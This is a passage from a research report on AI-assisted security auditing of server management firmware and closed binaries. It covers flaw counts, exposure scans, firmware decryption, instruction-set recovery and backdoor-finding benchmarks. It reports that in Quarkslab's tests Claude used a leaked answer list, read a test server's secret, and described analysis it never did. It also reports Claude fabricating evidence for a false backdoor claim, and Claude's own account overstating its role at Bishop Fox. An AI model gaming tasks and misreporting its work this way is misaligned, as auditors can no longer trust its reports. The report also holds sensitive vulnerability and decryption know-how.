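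| Nothing stops an attacker from resending old messages | 7 |
| A client can still choose a mode without signatures | 7 |
| The BMC decrypts a message before it checks the signature | 5 |
| A message that is too short makes a length calculation wrap around | 3 |
| A session is not tied to the client's network address | 1 |
| A group of five lesser issues, one of which can end a session | 1 |

The eight models made 72 of 96 possible detections (75%) across the twelve entries, an average of nine entries per model. All eight reported the same six entries, while only one model reported each of two other entries.

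Moore recommends running several models on the same file and counting how many agree, because agreement filters out noise. The count works well for deciding what to examine first. But keeping only the entries that at least five models reported would have removed three true ones, including the faulty length calculation, a kind of memory error that can let an attacker take over a program.

Only three models reported that error, which is a little surprising because memory errors usually remain visible after decompilation. But the decompiler has to guess variable types, and whether a length wraps around depends on its type and size, so the error may have been harder to notice.

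Agreement among the eight models also doesn't show that they reached a conclusion independently. The early password proof has been public knowledge since 2013, so their training data probably all included descriptions of it, and they may have recognised a well-known weakness more than discovered it.

The 75% probably overstates how much the models would find in unfamiliar firmware. At least one model reported each flaw on the list, so a flaw that all eight missed would not lower the figure. The figure also covers only one module, and newer models might do better. Moore also marks cases where a model overstated a flaw or described a security check that the code does not contain. The second mistake is especially dangerous in an audit, because a reader who believes the check exists will stop looking.

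### Failed experiments and false leads

The study produced 123 confirmed findings and 396 write-ups of failed experiments, about three for each finding. Moore's running counts show how much sorting the models' output needed. By 11 July, the firmware audits had raised 620 leads. Of these, 210 needed no further triage because they were known flaws, default passwords, shared keys or findings Moore had already accepted. Two days later, a separate count listed 313 items in triage, 273 of them still blocked.

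Moore describes five false leads that had looked convincing:

- A serial console seemed to expose its session token in web addresses, but the token was in a cookie.
- A mail function seemed open to injected commands, but a filter made them harmless just before use.
- A web server's session numbers seemed predictable, but they came from a hardware random number generator.
- A length check seemed to allow an overflow, but the wrapped value was a negative length that did no damage.
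- A file seemed to hold a shared secret key, but it contained only a list of challenge values.

In most of these five false findings, the suspicious code was real, but something elsewhere in the system explained it. Three still became draft advisories, and two went to a vendor, with caveats, despite human review and automatic attempts to refute them.

Fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to try to make it crash. Moore wrote four sets of fuzzing tests by hand for the parts of the firmware that anyone can reach before login, and none caused a crash. This doesn't show that those parts are free of memory errors, since four sets of tests can reach only a small part of the code and the study found several such errors by other means.

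Code reading also found no known flaws in bundled components, the open-source libraries and programs that vendors build into their firmware. Seven of the nine candidates produced by an outside set of tools were of this type. The likely reason is that such flaws are easier to find by identifying a component and its version, then looking them up in a public database, while a model that reads the code from scratch has to rediscover the flaw. Operators therefore have good reason to run an ordinary component scanner first and reserve the models for code that the vendor wrote.

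In July, the study found that a Lenovo XClarity Controller 2 could let a user with limited rights run commands with full privileges. The controller inserted text from the user's request into a system command without filtering out all the dangerous characters. runZero reserved a CVE number and reported the flaw through the CERT Coordination Center. Lenovo replied that it had discovered the flaw itself and fixed it in 2024, according to *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* by the runZero researcher todb (2026).

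The models had examined version 1.10 of the firmware, from around March 2023. Lenovo tested the report against the current version, 8.80, and could not reproduce the flaw. The public description of the 2024 fix was only one sentence long and did not name a function, so runZero could not have matched its finding to the fix from that description alone. According to runZero, an AI assistant is "ultimately a people-pleaser" and will find problems if the researcher's prompts suggest that it should. The company recommends involving a human expert early. Testing a finding against several firmware versions would catch more of these duplicates, but it uses more tokens and often requires real hardware.

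### How many devices are exposed

For the internet scan, Moore merged 79 searches of Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, into a list of 170,869 addresses. About 126,000 responded. A second set of 130,448 devices came from an anonymised sample of corporate networks, and nearly all of those were BMCs. In the Black Hat slides, Moore counts devices that an attacker could enter without any credential:

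| | Public internet | Corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the population | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open through flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open once the new findings are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The increase is the number of devices that were already open to attack before the study through flaws nobody had reported. It doesn't include devices that send out the early password proof, another weakness, which affected 18.6% of the internet devices and 47.4% of the corporate ones, with some overlap between the groups.

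The internet percentages are probably too low for real equipment. More than a fifth of the hosts that responded were honeypots, decoys that imitate a vulnerable device to attract attackers. The scanner recognised 27,796 honeypots and didn't test them, but they stayed in the total. Without them, the share of open devices would be about 29%, almost the same as on corporate networks. Moore also suspects survivor bias, presumably because the weakest devices on the internet don't stay there for long.

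The DEF CON slides give different figures for what Moore calls trivial exploitation, a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. These figures include default and weak passwords, which explains the higher starting points. However, the final internet figure is lower, which a wider definition should not cause, so the population was probably somewhat different too.

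Press reports also gave different counts. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* mentions more than a dozen new flaws, 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and 120,000 internal devices. The device counts cover all the devices that the scans found, only some of which are open to attack. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) covers a separate study by researchers at Lava, who found more than 36,000 internet-exposed controllers with a 13-year-old IPMI flaw.

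The corporate figures are more relevant to AI data centres, since a well-run operator keeps its BMCs off the internet. They are only a rough guide, because the sample covers many kinds of company and includes old equipment, and Moore does not give a separate figure for GPU servers.

New firmware doesn't solve every problem either. Moore found 694 HPE controllers, in 84 organisations, that still used their factory passwords. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for the iLO 4, so their owners had updated the firmware without changing the password.

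### Disclosure so far

Vendors were still preparing fixes at the time of the August conferences, so Moore withheld many details and left a whole part on types of flaw out of the DEF CON talk. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, lists eight affected implementations: OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. runZero began publishing the technical details on 15 September, starting with OpenBMC. It published its account of the Lenovo duplicate on 23 September and expected at that point to release more over the next few weeks.

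The total will be much smaller than 123. runZero describes a couple of hundred likely findings, about a hundred reserved CVE numbers and around 35 issues left to disclose after discussions with vendors. The conference slides also list 35 advisories, but they give the number of reserved CVEs as 35, not about a hundred. Either way, most of what the models first flagged will not become a public advisory, because some of it was wrong, some was already known, and some was probably too minor to need one.

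Operators can check their own equipment before the advisories come out, using OOBscan, the scanner Moore released as open-source software. It identifies a device, then runs only the checks that apply to that product. None of its checks are designed to cause damage.

Moore first recommends switching off IPMI where the server allows it and using only Redfish. This removes most of the flaws the study found, but some are in Redfish and the web software around it, including one that gives an attacker full control of the controller without a login.

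Moore also advises giving the BMC its own network port. On many boards it can share the host's port, which puts it behind network rules written for the server. An operator may then believe the BMC is on a protected management network when other machines can reach it. Where possible, each BMC should also have its own network segment, so that an attacker who takes over one can't use it to reach the rest.

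## Encrypted firmware and undocumented processors: what AI agents have managed

Ghidra can't decompile a program if the file is encrypted or if Ghidra has no description of the processor's instruction set, which defines the bit pattern for each operation. In 2026, several security companies tried using AI agents, models that can run tools and act on the results, to solve both problems. They used a firewall, a vape and some small test programs, not AI servers. But server firmware can also be encrypted or written for an undocumented processor, and the outcome again depends on where the key is and what the analyst has to start from.

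### SonicWall's encrypted image

SonicWall ships some of its firewall firmware in a proprietary encrypted format. A senior researcher at the security company Bishop Fox had worked out by hand how to decrypt it, and Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* tests how much of that work a model could repeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models, could use the decompiler Binary Ninja and run programs. It received an encrypted image for a virtual firewall, a decrypted file system copied from another version, and an instruction to decrypt the image. Nobody told it how the format worked or where to find the key.

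Claude recognised from the raw bytes that a common encryption tool had produced the file. The file also contained the password in encrypted form, but not the private key needed to decrypt it. Claude then decompiled the firewall's management program, which led it to HashiCorp Vault, the key-storage program that SonicWall includes on the appliance. Vault protects its contents with a master key. SonicWall had split this key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. Three were in a readable file because the appliance has to unlock Vault by itself.

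Claude combined the shares without help. Bishop Fox considers this the hardest cryptographic step, because one wrong constant in the arithmetic ruins the result without warning.

After that, Claude needed human help twice. It kept trying and failing to undo Vault's internal encryption by hand until the researchers suggested running SonicWall's own copy of Vault instead. Claude did the rest of that job alone, including replacing an expired login token. Later, the recovered private key seemed not to work, and a researcher asked whether Claude had tried other decryption settings. One of them worked and produced a readable archive of the whole appliance.

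Bishop Fox writes in places that the job took one human question, but elsewhere describes two human interventions. It also published Claude's account of the work, which overstates the agent's role by presenting the decision to run Vault as Claude's.

Bishop Fox sums up the result as "senior-level skill, junior-level autonomy". Claude knew the mathematics and the software well enough, but it did not reliably notice when it was stuck. The company therefore recommends that people supervise the direction of the work and check the results. A few lightly supervised sessions replaced several days of a senior researcher's time. Bishop Fox expects current models to get past the second problem, the decryption setting, without a hint.

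Two things made the task easier. The researchers knew that a solution existed, which someone opening a new format would not know, and they supplied the decrypted file system. They say the job would have been impossible from the encrypted image alone. Analysts of server firmware sometimes start from a similar position. For example, HPE released readable versions of its iLO 5 firmware before the encrypted ones.

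Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset*, from November 2026, is a second case. Nozomi, which protects industrial networks, released the AI-assisted tools after presenting them at the IoT Village, DEF CON's section on connected devices. Its researchers had used them to get from encrypted firmware to a chain of flaws that lets an attacker run code on a device remotely, without any action by the user. This result goes further than Bishop Fox's test, which ended with decryption, and is closer to what an auditor wants from a decrypted image. However, "AI-assisted" can cover almost any division of labour, so this is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

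### Keys in software and keys in the chip

If ordinary software decrypts a device's firmware, the key is in that software or somewhere the software can reach, as with Supermicro's encrypted backups. Anyone with a readable copy of the software can look for the key, as Claude did.

Decryption keys are sometimes easy to find. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), a study of a home camera, reports that TP-Link's firmware decryption keys were in open-source code the company had published. AI helped only a little, when the researcher used the chatbot Grok to find earlier research and an existing decryption tool. Researchers had also decrypted server firmware years before agents like Claude existed. Moore's conference slides, *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, list a 2019 project by a researcher named Niewohner that decrypted Supermicro's BMC firmware.

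The key can instead stay inside a chip, as with the secure element that protects Huawei's older BMC images. An agent can then read all the code that calls the chip without finding the key. Whether anyone can decrypt an image for NVIDIA's network cards will also depend on where the key is stored.

Keeping a key inside the chip may not protect the firmware if the device reveals too much when it uses that key. IOActive's *Two Oracles to Get One Key* (2026) describes an unnamed device that received encrypted firmware and kept its private key inside. The maker had never published even the matching public key. But the device returned different error messages depending on why it had rejected an altered update. An IOActive researcher used those messages to recover the key that encrypted the firmware within hours, without extracting the private key.

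IOActive's researcher did this a few years ago, and the account does not mention AI. An agent could probably do the repetitive part, but it would need a working device to query, whereas Claude worked entirely from copied files. A server owner trying something similar would also need the vendor to have made a similar mistake, because the method would fail if the device returned the same response to every bad update.

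### Working out an instruction set

The second obstacle, undocumented processors, does not apply to every chip in an AI server. Many BMCs use ARM processors and the firmware for NVIDIA's GSP is for RISC-V, and both architectures are publicly documented. Ghidra's processor descriptions, written in a language called SLEIGH, cover more than 35 processor families, according to *InSPECtor* (2026). For any other processor, somebody has to write a description before Ghidra can disassemble its code.

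Gastón Aznarez and Dan Borgogno of Faraday Security took apart a connected vape whose main chip, from the Chinese maker JieLi, uses an instruction set called pi32v2. Ghidra had no description of that instruction set, so it showed the firmware only as numbers. *No Spec, No Problem* explains how they combined language models with ordinary code to write the description. They started from JieLi's own disassembler, which prints the bytes of each instruction beside a readable version. The disassembler does not give the rules that connect the two, which Ghidra needs to decompile a program, but an analyst can work them out from enough examples.

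Damien Cauquil of the French security company Quarkslab was studying the same instruction set by hand, because a smartwatch that cost about 12 euros used it. Cauquil (2026), in *Rétro-ingénierie d’un micrologiciel pour architecture Pi32v2*, breaks down an instruction that puts the number 131 into the processor's register 7. That is the first line below. The other two follow from the rule that Cauquil worked out:

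```
r7 = 131     001 00011 0110 0 111
r2 = 131     001 00011 0110 0 010
r7 = 140     001 01100 0110 0 111
```

The last three bits change with the register, so they must hold its number (111 is 7 in binary, and 010 is 2). The second group changes with the value. The other bits stay the same in all three lines, so they identify the operation. But the second group in the first line is 3, not 131. Cauquil concluded that this operation adds 128 to the number in the instruction, which you can see only by comparing several examples.

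Faraday's first design used a language model for every step of this reasoning. The models were good at working out what an instruction meant, but they often confidently put a field in the wrong bit positions, even when they had the evidence to place it correctly. Aznarez and Borgogno therefore used ordinary code to group similar instructions, find the bits that change and decide which step comes next. The models interpret the readable text, settle ambiguous cases and write the part of the Ghidra description that defines what each instruction does.

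The tool uses ordinary code to test whether each proposed rule fits the examples. In a run on LEGv8, a simple teaching processor, this test caught a rule for a jump instruction that matched almost none of them, and the tool sent it back for another attempt. According to the tool's documentation, infobyte's *ISA_recovery*, Ghidra's own compiler must also accept each instruction before it enters the description. If the compiler rejects an instruction, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it, and unclear cases can go to a person.

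To measure accuracy, Faraday ran the tool on MIPS, a well-documented instruction set, so the output could be checked against known answers. The tool recovered about 98% of the instructions in the test program, and about 91% of the work needed no AI. Models have certainly seen MIPS in training, which could have inflated the result, but only through the small part of the work that they did.

Faraday does not give an accuracy figure for pi32v2. The finished description compiles, and Ghidra can use it to show functions and decompiled code, but neither proves that every instruction has the right meaning. Such descriptions are hard to get right even for experienced people, and *InSPECtor* studies how to find mistakes in them. Mistakes matter in an audit because they produce wrong decompiled code. If the description swaps "greater than" and "less than" in one instruction, every check that uses the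 instruction will appear reversed. Cauquil's description would be a good reference for checking Faraday's, but Aznarez and Borgogno do not report a comparison.

Both pi32v2 projects depended on the vendor's disassembler, a tool that many vendors do not publish. *InstrSem* (Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need one. Its tool runs an instruction on the real chip many times with different starting values, and infers what the instruction does from the changes. It recovered more than 97.81% of the basic 64-bit RISC-V instruction set correctly. Faraday plans to move towards this approach. But the method requires a chip that will run the analyst's own code, so it cannot be used on a processor that accepts only vendor-signed firmware.

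The example closest to an AI server is work on the iRISC processors in NVIDIA's ConnectX network cards. Rudloff (2025) built a partial Ghidra description of these processors without AI or a vendor's disassembler. The researchers had recognised a firmware routine for SHA-256, a published method of computing checksums, so they could use what the code should calculate to interpret its instructions. With the description, Ghidra showed the routine's loops but still marked some comparisons and branches as unknown.

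| Work | Processor | Starting point | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauquil, by hand | pi32v2 | Vendor's disassembler and an incomplete Ghidra description | About four weeks | 218 instructions added to the existing 80 |
| Aznarez and Borgogno, code and AI | pi32v2 | Vendor's disassembler | About two and a half hours, and $25 of computing | A description that Ghidra can load |
| Hetterich and colleagues, automatic | LA64, from the Chinese maker Loongson | A chip that runs the analyst's code | 77 hours | 136 instructions |
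| Rudloff, by hand | iRISC, in ConnectX cards | Firmware | Not stated | A partial description |

The first two times are not quite comparable. Faraday's figure excludes the work of building the tool, while Cauquil used the four weeks to understand nearly every instruction. Even so, if the job takes only hours, an analyst can repeat it for each unfamiliar chip in a server. The difficulty with network cards is getting a good disassembly to start from. The quality of Faraday's output depends on the disassembly it receives, so without a good one for iRISC, the tool would probably achieve much less.

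Cauquil did answer the original question about the watch in four weeks. It had no sensor that could measure a pulse, and the decompiled code showed that it displayed a random heart rate between 65 and 80.

### Agents on obfuscated programs

A vendor can also leave a program unencrypted but obfuscate it, which means making it hard to read, for instance by scrambling the order of its steps or replacing a simple calculation with a long equivalent. Quarkslab, which develops such protection, tested it after a customer said that AI had made it useless. Its researchers hid short texts in small ARM programs and told Claude Code to recover them within 80 minutes. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5.

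The agent often found the texts but never undid the obfuscation. It located the encrypted data, copied the few routines that used it, and ran them in Python or in an emulator. That is enough to extract a secret such as a key, but an auditor who wants to know what a whole program does would still have code that is almost impossible to read. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still makes attacks harder, but that AI lets an attacker run many attempts in parallel and overnight. It describes the tests as exploratory and gives no overall success rate.

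Moore does not list obfuscation among the reasons that BMC images failed to open, so what went wrong in the study may be the most useful part for server owners. The researchers had left a list of the hidden texts in one workspace. Claude found the list, returned the right answers and described in detail a decryption it never carried out. In another test, Claude had to forge a message to a server whose secret it did not know. After many failures, it noticed that the test server ran on the same computer and read the secret from there.

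An agent that audits firmware from a machine on a data centre's management network could take similar shortcuts. An operator should therefore give it copies of the files and separate test equipment, but no working passwords or keys.

Claude's scripts were also unreliable as evidence. Claude said that several of them emulated the program, but they only printed the correct text. In some of those sessions Claude had done real analysis by another method, so the answer was sound but the explanation was false. In others it had invented the result or carried it over from an earlier session. Quarkslab found no connection between how good a report looked and whether Claude had done the work behind it.

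Claude also misread harmless code. Some of the programs checked whether they were running in a debugger or an emulator, and Claude described these checks as signs of spyware or a backdoor. It then kept to this explanation and sometimes made up evidence for it. Server firmware is full of code that legitimately controls power, reads memory and opens network connections, so a similar mistake would be easy to make there.

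This matters less when the answer is easy to check. Bishop Fox could confirm its result without relying on Claude's account, by checking whether the decrypted image opened as a readable archive. An auditor can also run the agent's script on a second firmware version, which would expose an answer copied into the script. No such test exists for a report that a large program contains no backdoor, so the auditor has to look at what the agent examined and repeat at least some of that work.

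Emulation can also mislead. Quarkslab proposes that programs use signs of a debugger or an emulator when calculating a key. In the wrong environment, the program would produce plausible but false text instead of an error message. This would probably work well against an agent that stops at the first plausible answer. It would also work against an honest auditor, who could detect the false result only by comparing it with the output of a real device.

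## Controlled tests of AI on binaries

Nobody knows how many flaws a vendor's firmware contains, so a study like Moore's can count what the models found but not what they missed. Researchers can measure both if they plant a flaw themselves, write the whole program, or test an old version whose flaws the vendor has since fixed. Several groups did this in 2026.

### Backdoors in network software

BinaryAudit tests whether an AI agent can find a backdoor (a deliberately hidden way in) in a compiled program. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) built it at the company Quesma with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains, and describe the work in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd, the DNS and DHCP server dnsmasq and the SSH server Dropbear, then compiled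 them. BMCs also run web and SSH servers, so these programs are a fairly good match for server firmware.

The agent received the executable, Ghidra and other free tools, and had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. In a few tasks it received three files and had to pick out the altered ones. Other tasks used clean files, and the right answer was to report nothing. The researchers did not try hard to disguise the backdoors and expected a skilled person to spot them fairly easily.

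Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each found 49% of the backdoors, the best result, while GPT-5 found 2%. Some of the spread comes from settings, since GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% in its ordinary configuration and 46% at its highest reasoning effort. The newest model on the page is GPT-5.4, which found 18% at best, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, some of which are covered by other benchmarks.

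In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 found the lighttpd backdoor within five minutes. It listed the system functions that each of the server's libraries used, noticed one that runs shell commands, and traced it to the function that called it. The calling function's name, which mentioned a "debug header", was still readable in the file, and Claude treated it as a further sign of a backdoor. Stripped firmware would not have included this name.

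The dnsmasq backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a shell command, but mistook this for dnsmasq's normal script feature. It moved on without checking where the command came from.

Models also reported backdoors in 28% of the tests on clean files. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that one server would execute the value of a numeric setting as a command. In the source code, the server reads that value as a number and never executes it.

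### How often a flag would be right

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 17% of the clean files. Suppose that a server owner uses a model with these error rates to check 1,000 firmware images, one of which has a backdoor:

```
correct flags = 0.49 × 1   = 0.49
false flags   = 0.17 × 999 ≈ 170
share correct = 0.49 / (0.49 + 170) ≈ 0.3%
```

The owner would have about 170 clean images to investigate, with a roughly even chance that the backdoored one had also been flagged. Better detection would hardly help. If a model found every backdoor but still flagged 17% of clean files, about 0.6% of the files it flagged would have a backdoor. When backdoors are this rare, whether the tool is usable depends on its false-alarm rate. The assumed rate of one backdoored image in 1,000 is probably too high for firmware that comes straight from a vendor.

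Grabowski and colleagues want a practical tool to have a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. At a rate of 0.001%, with detection still at 49%, about 98% of flags in this example would be correct.

GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, apparently a far better result than Gemini's. But the test had only 33 tasks, and only some of them used clean files, which is too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A model with no false alarms on 30 clean files could still have a true rate of up to about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate of 0.001% or lower would take about 300,000 clean files with no false alarms.

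A second check on the flagged images can remove many false alarms. The table shows two possibilities for the same 1,000 images:

| Procedure | Expected correct flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.49 | 170 | 0.3% |
| A second check with the same error rates | 0.24 | 29 | 0.8% |
| A second check that confirms 90% of real backdoors and 1% of false alarms | 0.44 | 1.7 | 21% |

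Repeating a weak test halves the detection rate and still leaves 29 clean images on the list. Using a more accurate second test leaves about two images to review. Neither approach can detect a backdoor that the first test missed.

These figures also assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for two language models. Both may dismiss the backdoor for the same reason, that dnsmasq is known to run scripts. Agreement in Moore's eight-model comparison may also have reflected shared training data. A different kind of check would help more. Tracing where the command comes from would have exposed the dnsmasq backdoor and shown that Gemini's alarm was false.

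### Windows drivers and the crash test

A crash is a good second check for memory errors because it either happens or it doesn't. DeepBinary, the benchmark presented in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses this check. Agents received one of twelve closed Windows components at a time, such as a file-system driver or the network stack, along with Ghidra, a debugger and a test machine. They had no source code, internet access or hints about where to look. Each report had to include a program that crashed Windows and an explanation of the cause.

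An automatic judge then ran that program on four fresh virtual machines. If the program crashed at least one of them, a language model compared the explanation with the crash records and decided whether the flaw was valid and new. Each agent could write up to three million tokens per component, enough for about a day of work.

| Model | Reports | Valid, distinct flaws | Model cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
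| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | $165 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | $23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | $386 |

The judge rejected 58 of the 334 reports, and 56 of those never produced a crash on the fresh machines. Another 28 were valid but repeated a flaw the same model had already reported. An analyst who received only the remaining reports would have wasted very little time, unlike the server owner with 170 flagged images.

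GPT-6 Sol was the judge and also found the most flaws, so the researchers tested its judging separately. They attached wrong explanations to 30 real crashes, and it rejected all 30. Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same verdicts as judge. But the researchers wrote the wrong explanations themselves, and an agent's own mistakes might be harder to spot.

The agents worked on a version of Windows from December 2025. By September 2026 Microsoft had fixed 228 flaws in the same components, which gave Kim and colleagues an incomplete list to check the agents' findings against. Together, the seven models had found 58 of these flaws, about a quarter. They also found flaws that were not on the list. Across this experiment and a second one that varied the tools, the test programs for 146 distinct defects still crashed the September version. Of these defects, 82 could only crash the machine, 43 could leak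 information, and the other 21 were more dangerous because they might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges.

The logs also show that models often read a flawed function without reporting the flaw. The model comparison produced 110 findings that still worked in September. For 77 of these, another model had looked at the same function by the same point in its own budget and never reported a flaw there. For one of GLM's findings, all six other models had looked at the faulty function early on. An auditor therefore can't treat a function as safe just because a model examined it and reported nothing.

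Extra time helped some models much more than others. In the last third of their budgets, GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 flaws and Grok 4.7 found one. A server owner who sets a budget from one model's results could easily stop another too early, or keep paying for a model that has stopped finding flaws.

On firmware, the crash test can miss backdoors and login bypasses, such as the one in AMI's Redfish code, because they can work without crashing anything. The test also needs a working copy of the device that researchers can crash and restart thousands of times. In Moore's study, emulators provided this for some BMCs but not for HPE's.

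### Anthropic's results on closed software

In April 2026, Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview looks for flaws in closed programs. Mythos first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary. Anthropic then gives it both the reconstruction and the original binary, and asks it to find vulnerabilities and check its claims against the binary where appropriate. The company runs this several times on each program. Checking against the binary helps rule out flaws that exist only in code the model invented.

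Anthropic reported flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, ways to take down servers remotely, and smartphone firmware flaws that gave its researchers full control of the phone. The smartphone flaws are the closest of these results to server firmware. None of the flaws had a fix when Anthropic published the account, so it withheld the details and named no products.

Instead, Anthropic published two hashes, short strings computed from documents that it promised to release later. When a document is released, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed it since publishing the hash. Until then, a hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic did not say how many closed programs it tried, what the work cost, or what share of the model's reports were wrong.

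Anthropic's one figure for its reports in general is that security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 they reviewed. Anthropic also reported no false positives in its work on the open-source video software FFmpeg, because a tool called AddressSanitizer confirmed each memory error. Programmers normally build AddressSanitizer into a program when they compile it, which requires the source code, so this result does not apply to closed firmware.

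*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, also criticises the missing false-alarm rate. Severity ratings for selected reports don't show how many false claims people had to discard. Outsiders could not find out, because only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Later tests provide some of the missing numbers, but for other models and programs. DeepBinary counts failed reports, and Kim and colleagues say that several AI laboratories, including OpenAI, have used it to evaluate their newest models. High scores on other security benchmarks may not predict how well a model does this kind of work. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark starts from known flaws and does not restrict the model to binaries.

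### Software unlike the training data

Schneier and Lie also argue that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos to do worst on industrial control systems, medical device firmware and older embedded systems. Server firmware only partly resembles the training data, because it mixes familiar open-source programs with vendor code that few outsiders have seen.

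To test this, researchers need programs that no model can have seen. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 such programs from scratch, which took more than 5,000 hours of expert work. The programs average nearly 17,000 lines of code. The researchers compiled them in different ways, and added protections against analysis to some, to make 262 binaries with six tasks each. The programs include firmware for a locked-down microcontroller, which the agent has to take over step by step through its serial console. The benchmark, SRE-Bench, stays private so that future models cannot learn the answers. Some of its creators work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

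One experiment addresses the essay's argument directly. Two models had to work out three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways:

| Program | Source code | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Cost per binary for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small compressor, about 1,100 lines | Private | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 |
| Existing Gzip encoder with about 200 changed lines | Mostly public | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 |
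| Full-size compressor | Private | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $31.45 |

Familiarity clearly helps. Both models solved the altered Gzip program in about ten minutes. On the unfamiliar full-size program, GPT-5.6 Sol's costs were 14 times as high, and GPT-5.5 failed more often than not. But both models also solved the small private program every time, so novelty alone was not the obstacle.

The results for the whole benchmark fit the argument for most models but not for the strongest ones. Among the publicly available versions, Claude Fable 5.1 completed all six tasks on 27% of the binaries that the researchers could grade, GPT-5.6 Sol on 31% and GPT-6 Astra on 82%. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models internally, without safety restrictions or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 88% of single attempts, and at least one of four attempts succeeded on 99% of the binaries. Claude Opus 5.5 reached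 82% and 98% on the same two measures.

The figure for four attempts somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the grader knew which attempt was right. An auditor with four different answers about a vendor's firmware would have to work out which was right. GPT-6 Astra produced both successful and failed attempts for 69 of the 262 binaries.

A server owner also can't buy the unrestricted versions. The public GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 binaries, mainly because it often refused the task on safety grounds. Its success rate was 82% on those binaries, but 57% on all 262. It produced no gradable results for the firmware, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on every firmware binary that could count towards its score. Six firmware binaries from three programs are too few to rank the models, but an owner should check whether a model will do the work before choosing it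 for its score.

The Windows results are weaker evidence against Schneier and Lie because Windows, though closed source, is among the most studied programs in the world, and models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it. Even so, the findings probably weren't just memorized, since Kim and colleagues found that at most 27 of the 248 valid ones matched a fix that the model could have seen in training. Moore's results on BMC firmware are more relevant because much of that code is obscure, but Moore supplied expertise that the models lacked, such as how to load HPE's program correctly. This fits the essay's further point that an expert in a neglected field could use a model to attack systems that the model would not handle well alone.

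Another objection, from a reader's comment on the essay, is that software in these neglected fields is often so insecure that nobody needs a model as strong as Mythos to find its flaws. The simple buffer overflow in the login code of AMI's firmware supports this. A model may find more flaws in unfamiliar firmware than in the Linux kernel, even if it understands the firmware less well.

### Names and decompiled code

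How closely a decompiler recovers the original names, types or code is an incomplete measure, Spence and colleagues argue, because an agent can work out what a program does, or find a flaw in it, without any of the original names. DeepBinary's second experiment measured the practical effect instead. It gave GPT-6 Sol the same twelve Windows components with different tools and counted the flaws it found:

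| Tools | Average flaws found per run |
|---|---|
| Binary Ninja, with function names | 87 |
| IDA Pro, with function names | 85 |
| Ghidra, with function names | 70 |
| Ghidra, without names | 44 |
| No decompiler | 23 |

The commercial decompilers recovered more of the program's structure. In 3,873 functions that all three tools decompiled, IDA Pro gave a field name for 14% of the memory accesses at a fixed distance from an address, Binary Ninja for 9% and Ghidra for 2%. For the rest, the reader sees only a number, like the 4 and 8 that replaced `limit` and `reading` in the sensor example. The model may have found more flaws because of the better output, but two components accounted for most of the difference, and the statistical ranges are consistent with no difference. An owner could try both tools on a few images before paying for a licence.

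The choice of tool matters more for some languages. Grabowski and colleagues excluded Go programs from BinaryAudit because the free tools failed on them. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one 50 MB Go program and still gave wrong results, while IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code.

Removing names had a larger and more certain effect, a drop of 37%. Microsoft publishes function names for Windows, but many firmware vendors remove them, so the figure of 44 is a better guide to work on firmware than 70. All of the drop came from the file-system drivers. In SRE-Bench, removing names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by more than half, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol and the two public Claude models by 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra's score did not fall. The models in SRE-Bench had to work out what a program does, and finding an unknown flaw may depend more on names, even for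 a strong model.

### Analysts with and without a model

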